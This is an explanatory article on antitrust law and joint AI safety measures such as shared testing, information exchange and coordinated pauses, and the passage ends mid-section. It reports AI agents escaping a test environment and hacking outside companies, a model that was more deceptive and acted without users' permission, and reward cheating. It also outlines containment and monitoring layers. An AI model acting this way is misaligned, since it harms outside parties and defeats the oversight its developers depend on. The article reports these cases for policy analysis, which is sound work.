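# How competing AI developers can justify joint safety measures

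## Why rival AI developers act together on safety, and why they must justify it

A joint safety measure is anything that competing developers of artificial intelligence (AI) do together to reduce risk from AI. These developers are mainly the few companies that train the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. They compete for the same customers and engineers, and competition law (called antitrust law in the United States) limits what rivals may agree on, even when they mean well. An agreement that makes AI safer can therefore still be unlawful. Companies that want to act together need to show, preferably before they start, what they plan to do and why acting separately would not be enough.

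### Testing, exchanging information, pausing

In joint testing, developers examine each other's models or build common tests for them. OpenAI and Anthropic did this in 2025, in an evaluation exercise which they called the first of its kind. A rival's testers bring different methods and may find dangerous behaviour that the model's own developers missed. The 2025 exercise covered only models already on the market. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that fear of regulators may have kept unreleased models out of it.

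Information exchange covers accidents, near misses, test methods and defences. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an information-sharing agreement between its members in March 2025. Felstead (2025) observed in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that very few details of how it works are public. The details matter because a safety disclosure can also reveal commercial plans. If a developer tells its rivals that a certain trick defeats its model's safeguards, they can fix the same weakness in their own models. If it adds that the weakness will delay its next model by three months, they also know when to launch their own. Release dates, prices, costs and training plans are competitively sensitive information, meaning information that helps rivals predict each other's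 conduct.

A coordinated pause is an agreement among several developers to stop specified development or release work until stated conditions are met. For example, Felstead describes a proposed scheme in which a developer whose model fails a safety threshold notifies its competitors, and all of them halt work on models of that type until adequate safeguards are in place.

Felstead also lists shared computing power, jointly built models for safety research and common technical standards. But testing, information exchange and pauses cover most of what developers have tried or proposed, and the legal risk rises roughly in that order. Two companies can test each other's models and still decide separately what to build and when to sell it, but under a pause they no longer make that decision separately.

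### Why a developer hesitates to act alone

A developer that holds back a model to fix a safety problem loses sales, and its customers can move to a competitor that did not wait. If the competitor then releases a model with the same flaw, the public is hardly any safer and the careful developer has fallen behind. Economists call this a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all developers took care, but each has reason not to go first.

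In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", which urged the US government to back an international framework for slowing development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the signatories said that no company could slow down by itself because of "intense competitive pressure".

Mistrust makes this worse. A developer might accept the disadvantages of caution if it knew that its rivals accepted them too, but it usually cannot see what they do. According to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), one question that better evidence should settle is whether a developer can verify that its competitors follow good practice and do not cut corners to get ahead. Joint testing or sharing incident reports could supply some of that evidence.

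Still, developers do sometimes act alone. According to Axios, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company paused model training after its AI agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and hacked at least two outside companies. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks to pretraining (the long first stage of training) for the company's next model (quoted in Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*). Developers also have a commercial reason to be careful. Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, point out that companies compete on responsible development too, and that those which fall short of public expectations can lose business and reputation.

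These examples weaken the general claim that only joint action can work, but they do not refute it. A company that can pause for six weeks may be unable to pause for six months while its rivals carry on, and neither pause shows what would happen then. Developers therefore have to show that each measure requires joint action, which will be harder for some measures than for others.

### Why the law distrusts agreements between rivals

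Competition law rests on the idea that customers do better when each company decides for itself what to make, when to sell it and at what price. Rivals who decide these things together can all compete less hard without losing customers to each other. If AI developers agreed to slow down, subscribers might pay the same monthly fee for products that improved less, while the developers could spend less on training. On this view, competition is itself a protection, and Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* attributes roughly that position to Europe's top antitrust enforcer.

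Companies can easily use safety as cover for a commercial aim, because outsiders find safety claims hard to dispute and the claims are often partly true. In 1980, for example, the National Fire Protection Association, a private American body whose electrical code many states and cities adopt as law, was due to vote on approving plastic conduit, the tubing that carries wires through buildings. Conduit was traditionally made of steel. There was some scientific basis for concern that plastic might give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire, but steel producers also stood to lose sales. Steel interests recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic at its annual meeting, which rejected the proposal by 394 votes to 390 and returned it to committee. The fire risk was a fair question to raise, but the steel interests had packed the vote that decided it. In *Allied Tube & Conduit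 v. Indian Head* (1988), the US Supreme Court refused to shield the country's largest maker of steel conduit from antitrust liability.

In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a U.S. Chamber of Commerce collection of experts' views on safety cooperation between AI companies, one contributor warned of "a long history" of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

In AI, the suspicion is often that large developers might agree on tests and audits that they can easily afford and a start-up cannot. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US federal antitrust agencies, compared regulation combined with an antitrust exemption to "moat-digging". David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, made a similar objection when Amodei proposed mandatory audits and risk assessments, calling them "fixed costs that big labs can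 absorb" (quoted in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg*, 2026). Sacks was criticising proposed legislation, but a private agreement on the same requirements would raise the same worry, and no legislature would have voted for it.

### The law in outline

The central American rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. It applies only to agreements, but an unwritten common understanding between companies is enough. Section 1 does not cover a decision that a company makes alone, even if a rival later makes the same decision for its own reasons.

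OpenAI's charter shows how hard it can be to distinguish a company's own decision from an agreement between rivals. Its "Assist Clause" commits the company to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. (The charter defines this as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.) Felstead argues that a promise only to stop competing might count as OpenAI's own decision. But the other project would presumably have to accept OpenAI's assistance, and the two rivals may then have agreed that one of them will limit what it makes and sells.

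Once there is an agreement, American courts judge it in one of two ways. Some agreements, such as those to fix prices or divide up a market, are illegal per se, meaning the court condemns them without examining their effects or the parties' reasons. Most others fall under the rule of reason, by which the court weighs the agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. This test fits safety measures awkwardly because, although fewer accidents are plainly a benefit, it is disputed how far a court may count them as a benefit to *competition*.

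The choice between the two tests can decide a case, and a pause risks being judged under the per se test. A court could readily see it as a restriction of output, which Felstead notes is one of the classic restraints that Congress wrote the Sherman Act to stop. Joint testing is easier to defend because the companies are producing something together (knowledge about their models), and any restriction can serve that work. Lawyers call a restriction an ancillary restraint if it is subordinate to a lawful collaboration and reasonably necessary to make it work. For instance, two developers that test each other's unreleased models might agree that the testers will not pass what they learn to their own product teams. A restriction does not become ancillary merely by accompanying a lawful project, a point that the attorneys general of 11 states and the District of Columbia pressed on the federal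 agencies in 2026, according to Mondaq's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities For Competitor Collaborations*.

European Union law divides the question differently. Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict or distort competition. Article 101(3) then allows such an agreement if it meets four conditions:

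- it brings real benefits;
- consumers receive a fair share of them;
- the restriction is necessary to achieve them;
- competition remains in the market.

The companies must prove that they meet all four conditions. Hua and Belfield explain that EU competition law applies to any foreign company with customers or activities in the EU, including companies based in the United States.

In the United States, the Justice Department and the FTC enforce federal antitrust law. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can also sue, and private plaintiffs can claim treble damages, which are three times the loss they prove. Damages grow with the number of users. If a court found that an unlawful slowdown had cost each of ten million subscribers five dollars, the loss would be $50 million and the award $150 million. In Europe, fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover, and private claims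 may be higher still. Hua and Belfield cite a British claim against Mastercard for £14 billion on behalf of 46 million consumers, which followed a European Commission decision that had imposed no fine.

Legal exposure on this scale can deter a company even from a measure that a court would probably uphold. That is the most practical reason developers keep asking for legal protection.

### Exemption, safe harbour and guidance

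These words have different meanings, though the public argument often treats them as interchangeable. An exemption is a law that removes liability. In the United States it takes an act of Congress, and the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is a precedent close to AI. Under it, companies do not violate the antitrust laws when they exchange cyber threat indicators or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes, so a private plaintiff would have no antitrust claim over such an exchange.

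A safe harbour limits liability or enforcement within a defined zone. Its strength depends on who created it. Congress created a fairly strong one in the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which guarantees that courts will judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason and limits damages to the actual loss. Companies can still lose a case under the Act. It also excludes agreements that restrict output, so it would not protect a coordinated pause unless Congress amended it. Felstead proposes such an amendment for narrow, time-limited cases. In 2000, the two federal agencies issued guidelines on competitor collaboration that included "safety zones", which were weaker because they came from the agencies rather than Congress. The agencies withdrew those guidelines in December 2024.

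Guidance is an agency's statement of how it will apply existing law. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC stated that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A company can also ask the Justice Department about its own plans, and the department answers with a business review letter, in which it states whether it currently intends to challenge the proposed conduct.

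Agency guidance does not change a developer's antitrust liability. It governs only the agency's own enforcement decisions, though courts may find it persuasive. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* warns that private litigants may still sue AI companies over safety measures that regulators accept. A developer could therefore face a class action even after receiving a favorable letter from the Justice Department.

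This partly explains why companies and officials have talked past each other. An exemption would give the companies certainty, while guidance lets the agencies keep their discretion in a fast-changing industry. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, suggested in September 2026 that existing law could accommodate safety coordination, and offered to meet any developer with a concrete concern. His predecessor Jonathan Kanter said that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law does not forbid it. Most of the experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce similarly opposed a formal exemption but favoured guidance. Guidance seems a reasonable answer for technical warnings about threats and vulnerabilities, since the 2014 statement offers a model. It helps much less with agreements about the pace of development, which that statement did not address.

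### From an appendix to a lawsuit

The question entered AI through research on trust. In April 2020, Brundage and colleagues published a report mainly about how developers could support their safety claims with evidence. They recommended that developers share more information about AI incidents, including through collaborative channels, and addressed "Cooperation and Antitrust Laws" only in an appendix.

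A year later, Hua and Belfield analysed the legal problem at length under EU law. They examined fourteen forms of cooperation, from information exchange and standard-setting to the Assist Clause and a "Windfall Clause" under which companies would redistribute exceptionally large profits. They concluded, fairly optimistically, that these strategies should not raise serious competition concerns if carefully structured. They assumed that both competition law and cooperation were worth having, and did not try to weigh one against the other. Much of the cooperation they discussed had not yet happened.

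In 2024 Anthropic asked the US government for guidance on what safety coordination the law permits. At the end of that year, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which left companies with less guidance than before. The agencies did not open an inquiry into possible new guidelines until February 2026.

The dispute became public on 12 September 2026, when Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down together and asking the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Executives at rival companies endorsed the essay the same day. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that within a week, paying users of four chatbots had sued the four companies over what they called an illegal deal. Huamani (2026) explains in *Lawsuit says Anthropic,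 OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs accept that each company may decide on its own to slow down, but object to the companies agreeing to do so.

How much protection the industry wants is unclear. Amodei's proposed waiver was narrow, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request a ruse.

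By early December 2026 Congress had passed no new law on the matter. The subscribers' case was continuing, and *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that a judge had refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case. Developers also faced pressure from the opposite direction. In November four non-profit organisations asked a California court to stop five developers from building or deploying new models, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI are defendants in both suits.

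### The order of the work

A company that wants to defend a joint measure needs a written justification, prepared before the measure starts, that explains what the measure is, why it is needed, and what benefits and harms the participants expect. The company first describes the measure exactly, along with the counterfactual, meaning what each developer would probably do without it. It then determines whether safety counts as a legal reason for the measure, and under which test. Estimating benefits and harms makes sense only after these two steps.

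Those estimates shape the design. Joint tests, information exchanges and pauses each need their own limits, and for each the developers should look for a less restrictive alternative, one that achieves most of the safety benefit with less harm to competition. Someone outside the group should review the plan before it starts. The participants then have to keep records, monitor the measure's effects on safety and competition, and end it when the reason for it no longer applies. The AI industry's existing arrangements can be compared with the same steps to find gaps in their justification.

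## Describing the measure and what would happen without it

Suppose two AI developers, A and B, promise to "work together to test advanced models before release". This could mean that their engineers compare notes every few months. It could also mean that neither company releases a model until the other approves, which would give each a veto over its rival's products. Nobody can weigh the benefits and harms of the promise without knowing which of these it means, so a written justification has to start with an exact description.

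### What the description must fix

The description names the companies that take part and the models and activities that the measure covers. It also sets out what each company gives up, how long the measure lasts, who decides disputes and which developers stay outside. A and B might do this badly or well:

| | Vague version | Precise version |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Leading developers | A and B |
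| Models and activities | Testing of advanced models | Each company tests the other's next flagship model once, for the ability to break into computer systems |
| What each gives up | Time for appropriate testing | Each waits for the other's test report before release, for at most 15 working days, and then decides alone whether and when to release |
| Duration | Ongoing | 1 January to 31 December 2027, without automatic renewal |
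| Disputes | The companies consult each other | An independent laboratory decides whether a test falls within the agreed scope |
| Outsiders | No mention | All other developers, who may use the test methods free of charge |

The precise version is less comfortable for the companies because they have to admit that each may need to keep a finished model off the market for three weeks. But it also lets them argue that this restriction is small and ends with the testing. After the report, each company decides alone whether to release its model, even if the model did badly. If A and B want a bad result to stop a release, they need rules on what triggers the stop and what lifts it, and the measure becomes a coordinated pause.

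If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to "pause training", they could stop quite different work and each believe it had kept its word. In August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for deployment. In this training stage, a model earns rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer but continued smaller-scale training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Anthropic's delay, which Amodei announced in November, covers the pretraining of its next model but not small-scale research and development, as Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports.

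Determining which models are advanced enough to count is harder still. OpenAI has proposed common capability thresholds based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI also calculates its published figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. For now, naming the models is probably safer than relying on a threshold that each company calculates for itself.

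A and B should also specify when their joint delay will end. Anthropic moved its pretraining from November to January 2027 and will wait longer if its safeguards are not ready by then. A single company can reasonably leave its own delay open in this way, but if A and B did the same jointly, they could keep new products off the market for as long as it suited them.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

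Once the measure is clear, the companies have to show why it is justified. The safety case is a useful model for this. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Engineers have long written safety cases in industries where failures can kill people. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents them as one way for AI developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

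A safety case can be set out as claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement the reader is asked to accept, the evidence is the facts offered to support it, and the argument explains why they do. A and B might claim that B's testers will find dangerous abilities that A's testers miss. Their evidence could be an earlier exchange in which B's team found four such abilities in A's previous model. The argument would be that B's team uses different methods of attack, and that the new model is similar enough to the old one for the result to apply to it too.

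Separating the three helps a critic find the weak point. Someone might accept that B's team found four dangerous abilities but still reject the claim, because A has since hired its own specialists and now uses the same methods. Ordinary memorandums tend to present the evidence and the conclusion without explaining how the company got from one to the other, so the reader has to guess.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, sets out what such an argument could cover for one developer. OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" because AI is harder to analyse than aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning,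 not deployment.

The technical part has three layers. The first is alignment training, which aims to make the model act as its developers intend. Staff and AI agents check the training data and repair faulty exercises so that the model does not earn rewards for cheating. The second layer is containment. The developer isolates the model, attacks its own barriers to find gaps, and records the model's actions in logs that nobody can alter. The third layer is live monitoring, which pauses a run automatically if no one responds to a priority alert in time.

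The guidelines also set out how people should challenge the safety case. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone from another team looks for flaws in the case and writes a dissent report, which includes a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to reply. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If a new problem later undermines the safety case, OpenAI plans to pause all affected runs.

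By November, OpenAI had reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and that its new requirements were slowing releases. This is the company's own account, but it suggests that the safety cases have some effect on its decisions.

A and B could borrow much of this, but a safety case for one developer covers only whether that developer's work is safe enough. To justify a joint measure, A and B would also need to show, with separate evidence for each claim, that cooperation achieves something they would not achieve separately, that no less restrictive alternative would do nearly as well, and that the measure still works if other developers don't join. For the first claim, A might produce a record showing that it had asked B for access to a model and B had refused because A offered nothing in return.

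The veto is harder to adapt to a joint measure than the dissent report. When OpenAI's chief scientist stops a training run, OpenAI has made its own decision, but if B's chief scientist could stop A's run, two competitors would be deciding together what one of them may build. For the dissent report, A and B could ask the writer to argue that both companies would have done the same thing without the joint measure.

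### What each developer would have done anyway

A joint measure deserves credit only for the difference it makes, so developers A and B have to estimate the counterfactual, meaning what each would have tested, disclosed and waited for on its own.

What would happen without a joint measure can differ for each part of it. A presumably tests its own models already, so the joint test adds only what B's team finds that A's tests miss. A might also have hired an independent laboratory, in which case B's team adds less. If A would have waited ten working days for its own tests to finish, an agreed wait of fifteen adds five days.

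An agreement to disclose safety findings to rivals may mainly make disclosure faster. OpenAI's guidelines already call for publishing the findings of serious incident investigations once they end, and for notifying affected outsiders as soon as possible. Agreeing to share the same findings with rivals could still help if the rivals learned of a weakness weeks earlier, but developers could not count the whole disclosure as a benefit of the agreement.

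The account of what would happen without the measure should also include promises developers have already made. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a model that reaches "High" capability in a tracked area, such as cybersecurity, to have sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. If OpenAI keeps that promise, a joint rule with the same content changes nothing at OpenAI, so its benefit would have to come from the other participants.

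A and B should base the estimate on the plans each had before their talks began. A company that has spent two months discussing a joint delay may have postponed its own plans, so its current schedule could be a poor guide to what it would have done alone.

### When a promise is needed and when information is enough

The usual case for joint measures rests on the collective action problem between developers. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield made this argument about a race to the bottom on safety in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). The trouble, in a passage that Felstead quotes, is that "each agent believes it is in their interest to defect rather than cooperate". (To defect here means to carry on while others hold back.)

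The word "believes" can cover two different situations. A developer may expect to gain by defecting whatever its rivals do, or it may defect only because it expects them to defect, and would gladly hold back if it could be sure they would too. Two small tables show why the difference matters.

In both cases, A and B have each finished a model with a serious flaw, and each can either hold it back to fix the flaw or release it now. The numbers, with A's listed first, rank the outcomes for each company, counting profit and safety together. They are invented, and only their order and relative size matter.

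In the first table, a company that releases while its rival holds gets 4.

| | B holds | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A releases** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds, A gets 3 by holding and 4 by releasing. If B releases, A gets 1 by holding and 2 by releasing. A does better by releasing in either case, and so does B. Both therefore release and get 2, although they would each have gotten 3 if both had held. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Axios used as a comparison for the AI companies in 2026.

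An enforceable commitment would help if it carried a penalty of more than 1 for releasing. With a penalty of 1.5, for example, a company would get 2.5 from releasing alone and 0.5 if both released, so each would prefer to hold whatever the other did. Information does not solve the problem, because if A had proof that B was holding, A would only learn that it could get 4 by releasing.

In the second table, a company that releases alone gets a payoff of only 2.5, perhaps because customers distrust a company that ignored a known flaw, or because an accident would bring lawsuits.

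| | B holds | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 3, 3 | 1, 2.5 |
| **A releases** | 2.5, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now A prefers to hold if B holds, since 3 is more than 2.5. It still prefers to release if B releases. Its choice therefore depends on how confident it is about B. If *p* is the probability that B holds, then A can expect:

- from holding, 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*;
- from releasing, 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 0.5*p*.

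Holding is better for A when *p*, the probability it assigns to B holding, is greater than two thirds. If A thinks B is 50% likely to hold, it expects 2 from holding and 2.25 from releasing, so it releases. If reliable evidence raises that probability to 90%, holding is worth 2.8 and releasing 2.45, so A holds without having promised anything. B could also go first by holding openly and letting A check.

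If the second table describes the situation, A and B can probably get most of the safety benefit by showing each other that they are holding back their releases. A binding agreement not to release would then be hard to defend legally as necessary, because a less restrictive alternative exists. A and B would still need to limit what they share, since evidence that a rival is holding back can also reveal its release plans.

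If the first table applies, the companies have a real argument that only a restrictive agreement will work, but that does not make the agreement lawful. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) points out that commitment, verification and consequences for defection make a pause effective but would also prove to a court that competitors had made an agreement.

The tables describe a single decision, but developers release models repeatedly. Even with the first set of numbers, A might hold because B would otherwise stop cooperating next time. By releasing early, A would gain 1 now and lose 1 in every later round, so holding is in A's interest if A values each round at least half as much as the one before. This incentive is weaker if one early release could give A a lasting lead, as many people in the industry fear.

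### What the developers' behaviour reveals

The developers' past delays are the most obvious evidence. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks in July 2026, after the model behaved in ways that earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI paused some training in August, and in September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what its *People must remain in control of the future* calls "a real competitive cost". Anthropic's delay came next.

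These delays fit neither table, because in both a company that holds while its rival releases gets 1 when it could have had 2 by releasing too. A developer that delays anyway, with no assurance about its rivals, apparently thinks a delay of that length is worthwhile whatever they do. So a delay of a few weeks may not need a joint measure, and A and B would have to justify the additional time that neither would take alone.

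Anthropic's delay is better evidence than OpenAI's of what a developer will do voluntarily. OpenAI had just had serious security incidents, and a company in that position may have little choice but to delay. Amodei wrote that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted Anthropic's delay, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is weaker evidence. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking users' permission. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Altman called the decision the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. Withholding a model for that reason does not show that a company would withhold a dangerous one that customers wanted.

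The same blogger suggested that Anthropic, which then had a lead, should hold back its strongest new models until about the end of the year unless OpenAI released an upgrade or someone caught up. Anthropic could have done this alone, and OpenAI could have seen it. But a leader gives up less by waiting than a company that is behind, so their payoffs may differ. If A has the payoffs in the second table and B has those in the first, B will release no matter what A does, and A, knowing this, will release too. The companies therefore need evidence about every participant, not just the most cautious one.

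Safety policies can help if they state how a developer will respond to its competitors. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that early policies set conditions for halting development or deployment when a developer's own safeguards were insufficient. A firm promise of this kind suggests that the developer would stop even if its rivals did not. A clause that let the developer relax its safeguards once a rival released a similar model without them would suggest the opposite. But such a clause would not show which of the two tables applies, because in both a company prefers to release when its rival does.

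The two tables differ in what a developer does when it knows that its rivals are holding back. Anthropic has said that it expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too, which, taken at face value, matches the second table. But a company facing the first table would have reason to say the same, since it would gain most if its rivals held back and it did not. The Assist Clause in OpenAI's charter is weak evidence about ordinary releases because it covers such an unusual situation.

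Past failures to cooperate are just as ambiguous. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking all AI developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. Felstead says this was because none could be confident the others would follow. That explanation fits the second table, but no developer would have paused under the first table either.

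The companies' internal records probably contain better evidence. A board paper written before any joint talks might show that managers would have delayed a release if they had known a rival was delaying too. It might also show that they saw a rival's delay as a chance to take its customers.

### Two common mistakes

The benefit of a joint measure depends on what each company would have done without it, and companies that want the measure are tempted to assume the worst. Suppose A and B agree to hold their models for eight weeks and claim credit for all eight, assuming that both would otherwise have released at once. If A would have waited six weeks alone and B two, the agreement adds two weeks at A and six at B. The measure may still be worthwhile, but it adds only half the delay the companies claimed. It is no safer to assume that every developer would always behave as well as it did in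 2026. thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes does not.

The other mistake is to leave out developers who have not joined. Anthropic has warned that a slowdown that lets the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. US companies and officials worry particularly about China, where developers of open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) are closing the gap, according to Axios.

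The payoff tables can also include a third developer, C, that stays outside the agreement. Suppose that when A and B hold, they each get 3 if C also holds but only 1 if C releases a comparable model, and that they each get 2 if all three release. If *q* is the probability that C holds, A and B can each expect 1 + 2*q* from their agreement, which is more than 2 only if *q* is above one half. If C is more likely to release, A and B do worse with the agreement than without it, and the public faces C's flawed model anyway. The result would change if C were a year behind and its model were much less dangerous, but A and B would have to give evidence of that.

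## Whether safety counts as a justification in competition law

Even if developers A and B can describe their measure exactly and have good evidence that neither would adopt it alone, an American court may refuse to consider the safety benefit. Courts can count safety when cooperation gives customers a safer product than the companies would have made separately, but not when the companies are really arguing that competition itself is too dangerous. European law leaves more room for a safety argument, but the companies carry a heavy burden of proof.

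### Whether there is an agreement

Section 1 does not cover decisions that a company makes alone. Felstead notes that courts have also declined to find a violation in tacit coordination, in which rivals watch and follow each other without any mutual commitment. He therefore sees little risk in truly voluntary pauses, including those that developers make under public pressure.

Conditional promises are riskier. If one developer announces that it will stop provided a rival does, and the rival publicly accepts, a court could infer an agreement from the two statements even though nobody signed anything. Anthropic has said it expects it would pause if its rivals verifiably did so. That statement is not an agreement, but a matching reply from a rival might help a plaintiff argue that there was one.

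Developers cannot easily avoid the problem by using an intermediary. Felstead examines one version of a pause in which each developer signs a separate contract with the same outside auditor, rather than with each other, and promises to stop certain work whenever the auditor reports that any developer's model has failed a test. He thinks this is easier to defend than a direct pact, particularly if the auditor is independent and has no discretion over the results, but that it may still function as a coordinated limit on output.

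### Whether it is a naked limit on output

Lawyers call a restraint "naked" when it limits competition without serving any wider collaboration. The leading case on such restraints concerns college football. The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), through which American colleges run their sports, limited the number of games on television. No team could appear more than six times in two years, and the association effectively fixed the price of each game. On one weekend in 1981, four colleges received the same fee even though a network showed Oklahoma against Southern California, two of the top five teams, on more than 200 stations and Citadel against Appalachian State on four.

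In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court said that courts ordinarily condemn price-fixing and output limits between competitors as illegal per se. It made an exception for the NCAA because teams cannot sell a contest without agreeing on some rules, such as the size of the field. The Court also accepted that colleges needed a common rule against paying players, since a college that adopted the rule alone might soon be unable to compete on the field.

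AI developers make much the same argument about safety. For the NCAA, the argument only persuaded the Court to judge its television plan under the rule of reason, and the NCAA still lost. The trial court had found that colleges would televise many more games without the plan. The NCAA claimed that limiting televised games kept teams evenly matched, but its other rules already did this as far as the NCAA could, and college basketball had stayed balanced without a comparable plan. The Court added that good motives do not make an anticompetitive practice lawful.

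Two dissenting justices thought this too commercial a view of college sport. They saw amateur athletics as a public good that a perfectly competitive market would probably fail to provide, because no college could trust its rivals to keep the same standards. A developer that asks a court to excuse a pause because it would stop a race is making an argument much like the dissenters', which did not prevail.

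The exception for sports leagues will not help AI developers much, because companies already sell chatbots without a joint pause. Developers could argue that customers want independently tested AI as a distinct product, and that it needs common test rules just as college football needs rules on who may play. That argument might support a shared testing programme. A cap on the number or power of new models looks more like the NCAA's limits on televised football games, which the US Supreme Court struck down in 1984.

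The lawyers in the U.S. Supreme Court case *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Assn* (1990) had a more sympathetic cause. About 100 lawyers in Washington handled most of the court-appointed work for poor criminal defendants, at $30 an hour in court and $20 outside it. In September 1983, around 90% of them refused new cases until the city paid more. Within ten days, officials feared that the criminal justice system would collapse, and the city raised the rate to $35.

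The Court was willing to assume that the old fees were unreasonably low and that defendants got better representation afterwards. It still held the boycott unlawful, as a naked restraint on price and output, and said that it was not the role of judges to assess the social utility of price-fixing. It also rejected a requirement that the government first prove the lawyers had significant market power. If a court classifies a pause in the same way, the developers may never get to present their safety evidence.

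The lawyers also argued that they had only been trying to obtain legislation. The Court distinguished between asking for a law that would restrain competition, which is lawful, and restraining competition to get a law. AI developers may therefore lobby together for a mandatory pause, but they may not jointly withhold models until Congress passes one.

Developers that agreed to pause would reply that the lawyers wanted higher pay, while the developers would be giving up revenue. This is a real difference, but plaintiffs could answer that companies that slow down together keep their market positions and spend less on training.

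### Whether the limit serves a real collaboration

The law of ancillary restraints goes back to an English dispute about a bakery, *Mitchel v. Reynolds* (1711). The seller had promised the buyer not to compete with him for a limited time in the area the bakery served. Without that promise, a buyer would pay less, since the seller could open next door and win back the customers. The court upheld the promise because it made the business easier to sell and restricted the seller no more than the sale required.

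A and B can defend their agreed wait of up to 15 working days in the same way. A test before release is of little use if A releases the model while B's team is still looking for flaws. But if the team finishes in five days, A should be free to release the model then, because the other ten days serve no purpose. If the companies also agreed not to begin training their next models for six months, that promise would not be necessary for the test, and a court would judge it separately.

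Genuine collaborations do not get unusually lenient treatment either. In *NCAA v. Alston*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2021) applied the ordinary rule of reason to limits on what colleges could give their athletes, although the NCAA asked for great deference because it was a joint venture whose members must cooperate.

### Which benefits count

Under the rule of reason, the plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies must then show that it benefits competition, and the plaintiff can respond that the companies could have achieved the same benefit by less restrictive means. Courts sometimes shorten the first step, in a "quick look", when the harm is obvious to anyone with a basic grasp of economics. The companies make their safety argument at the second step, and the case that most limits it is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United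 States* (1978).

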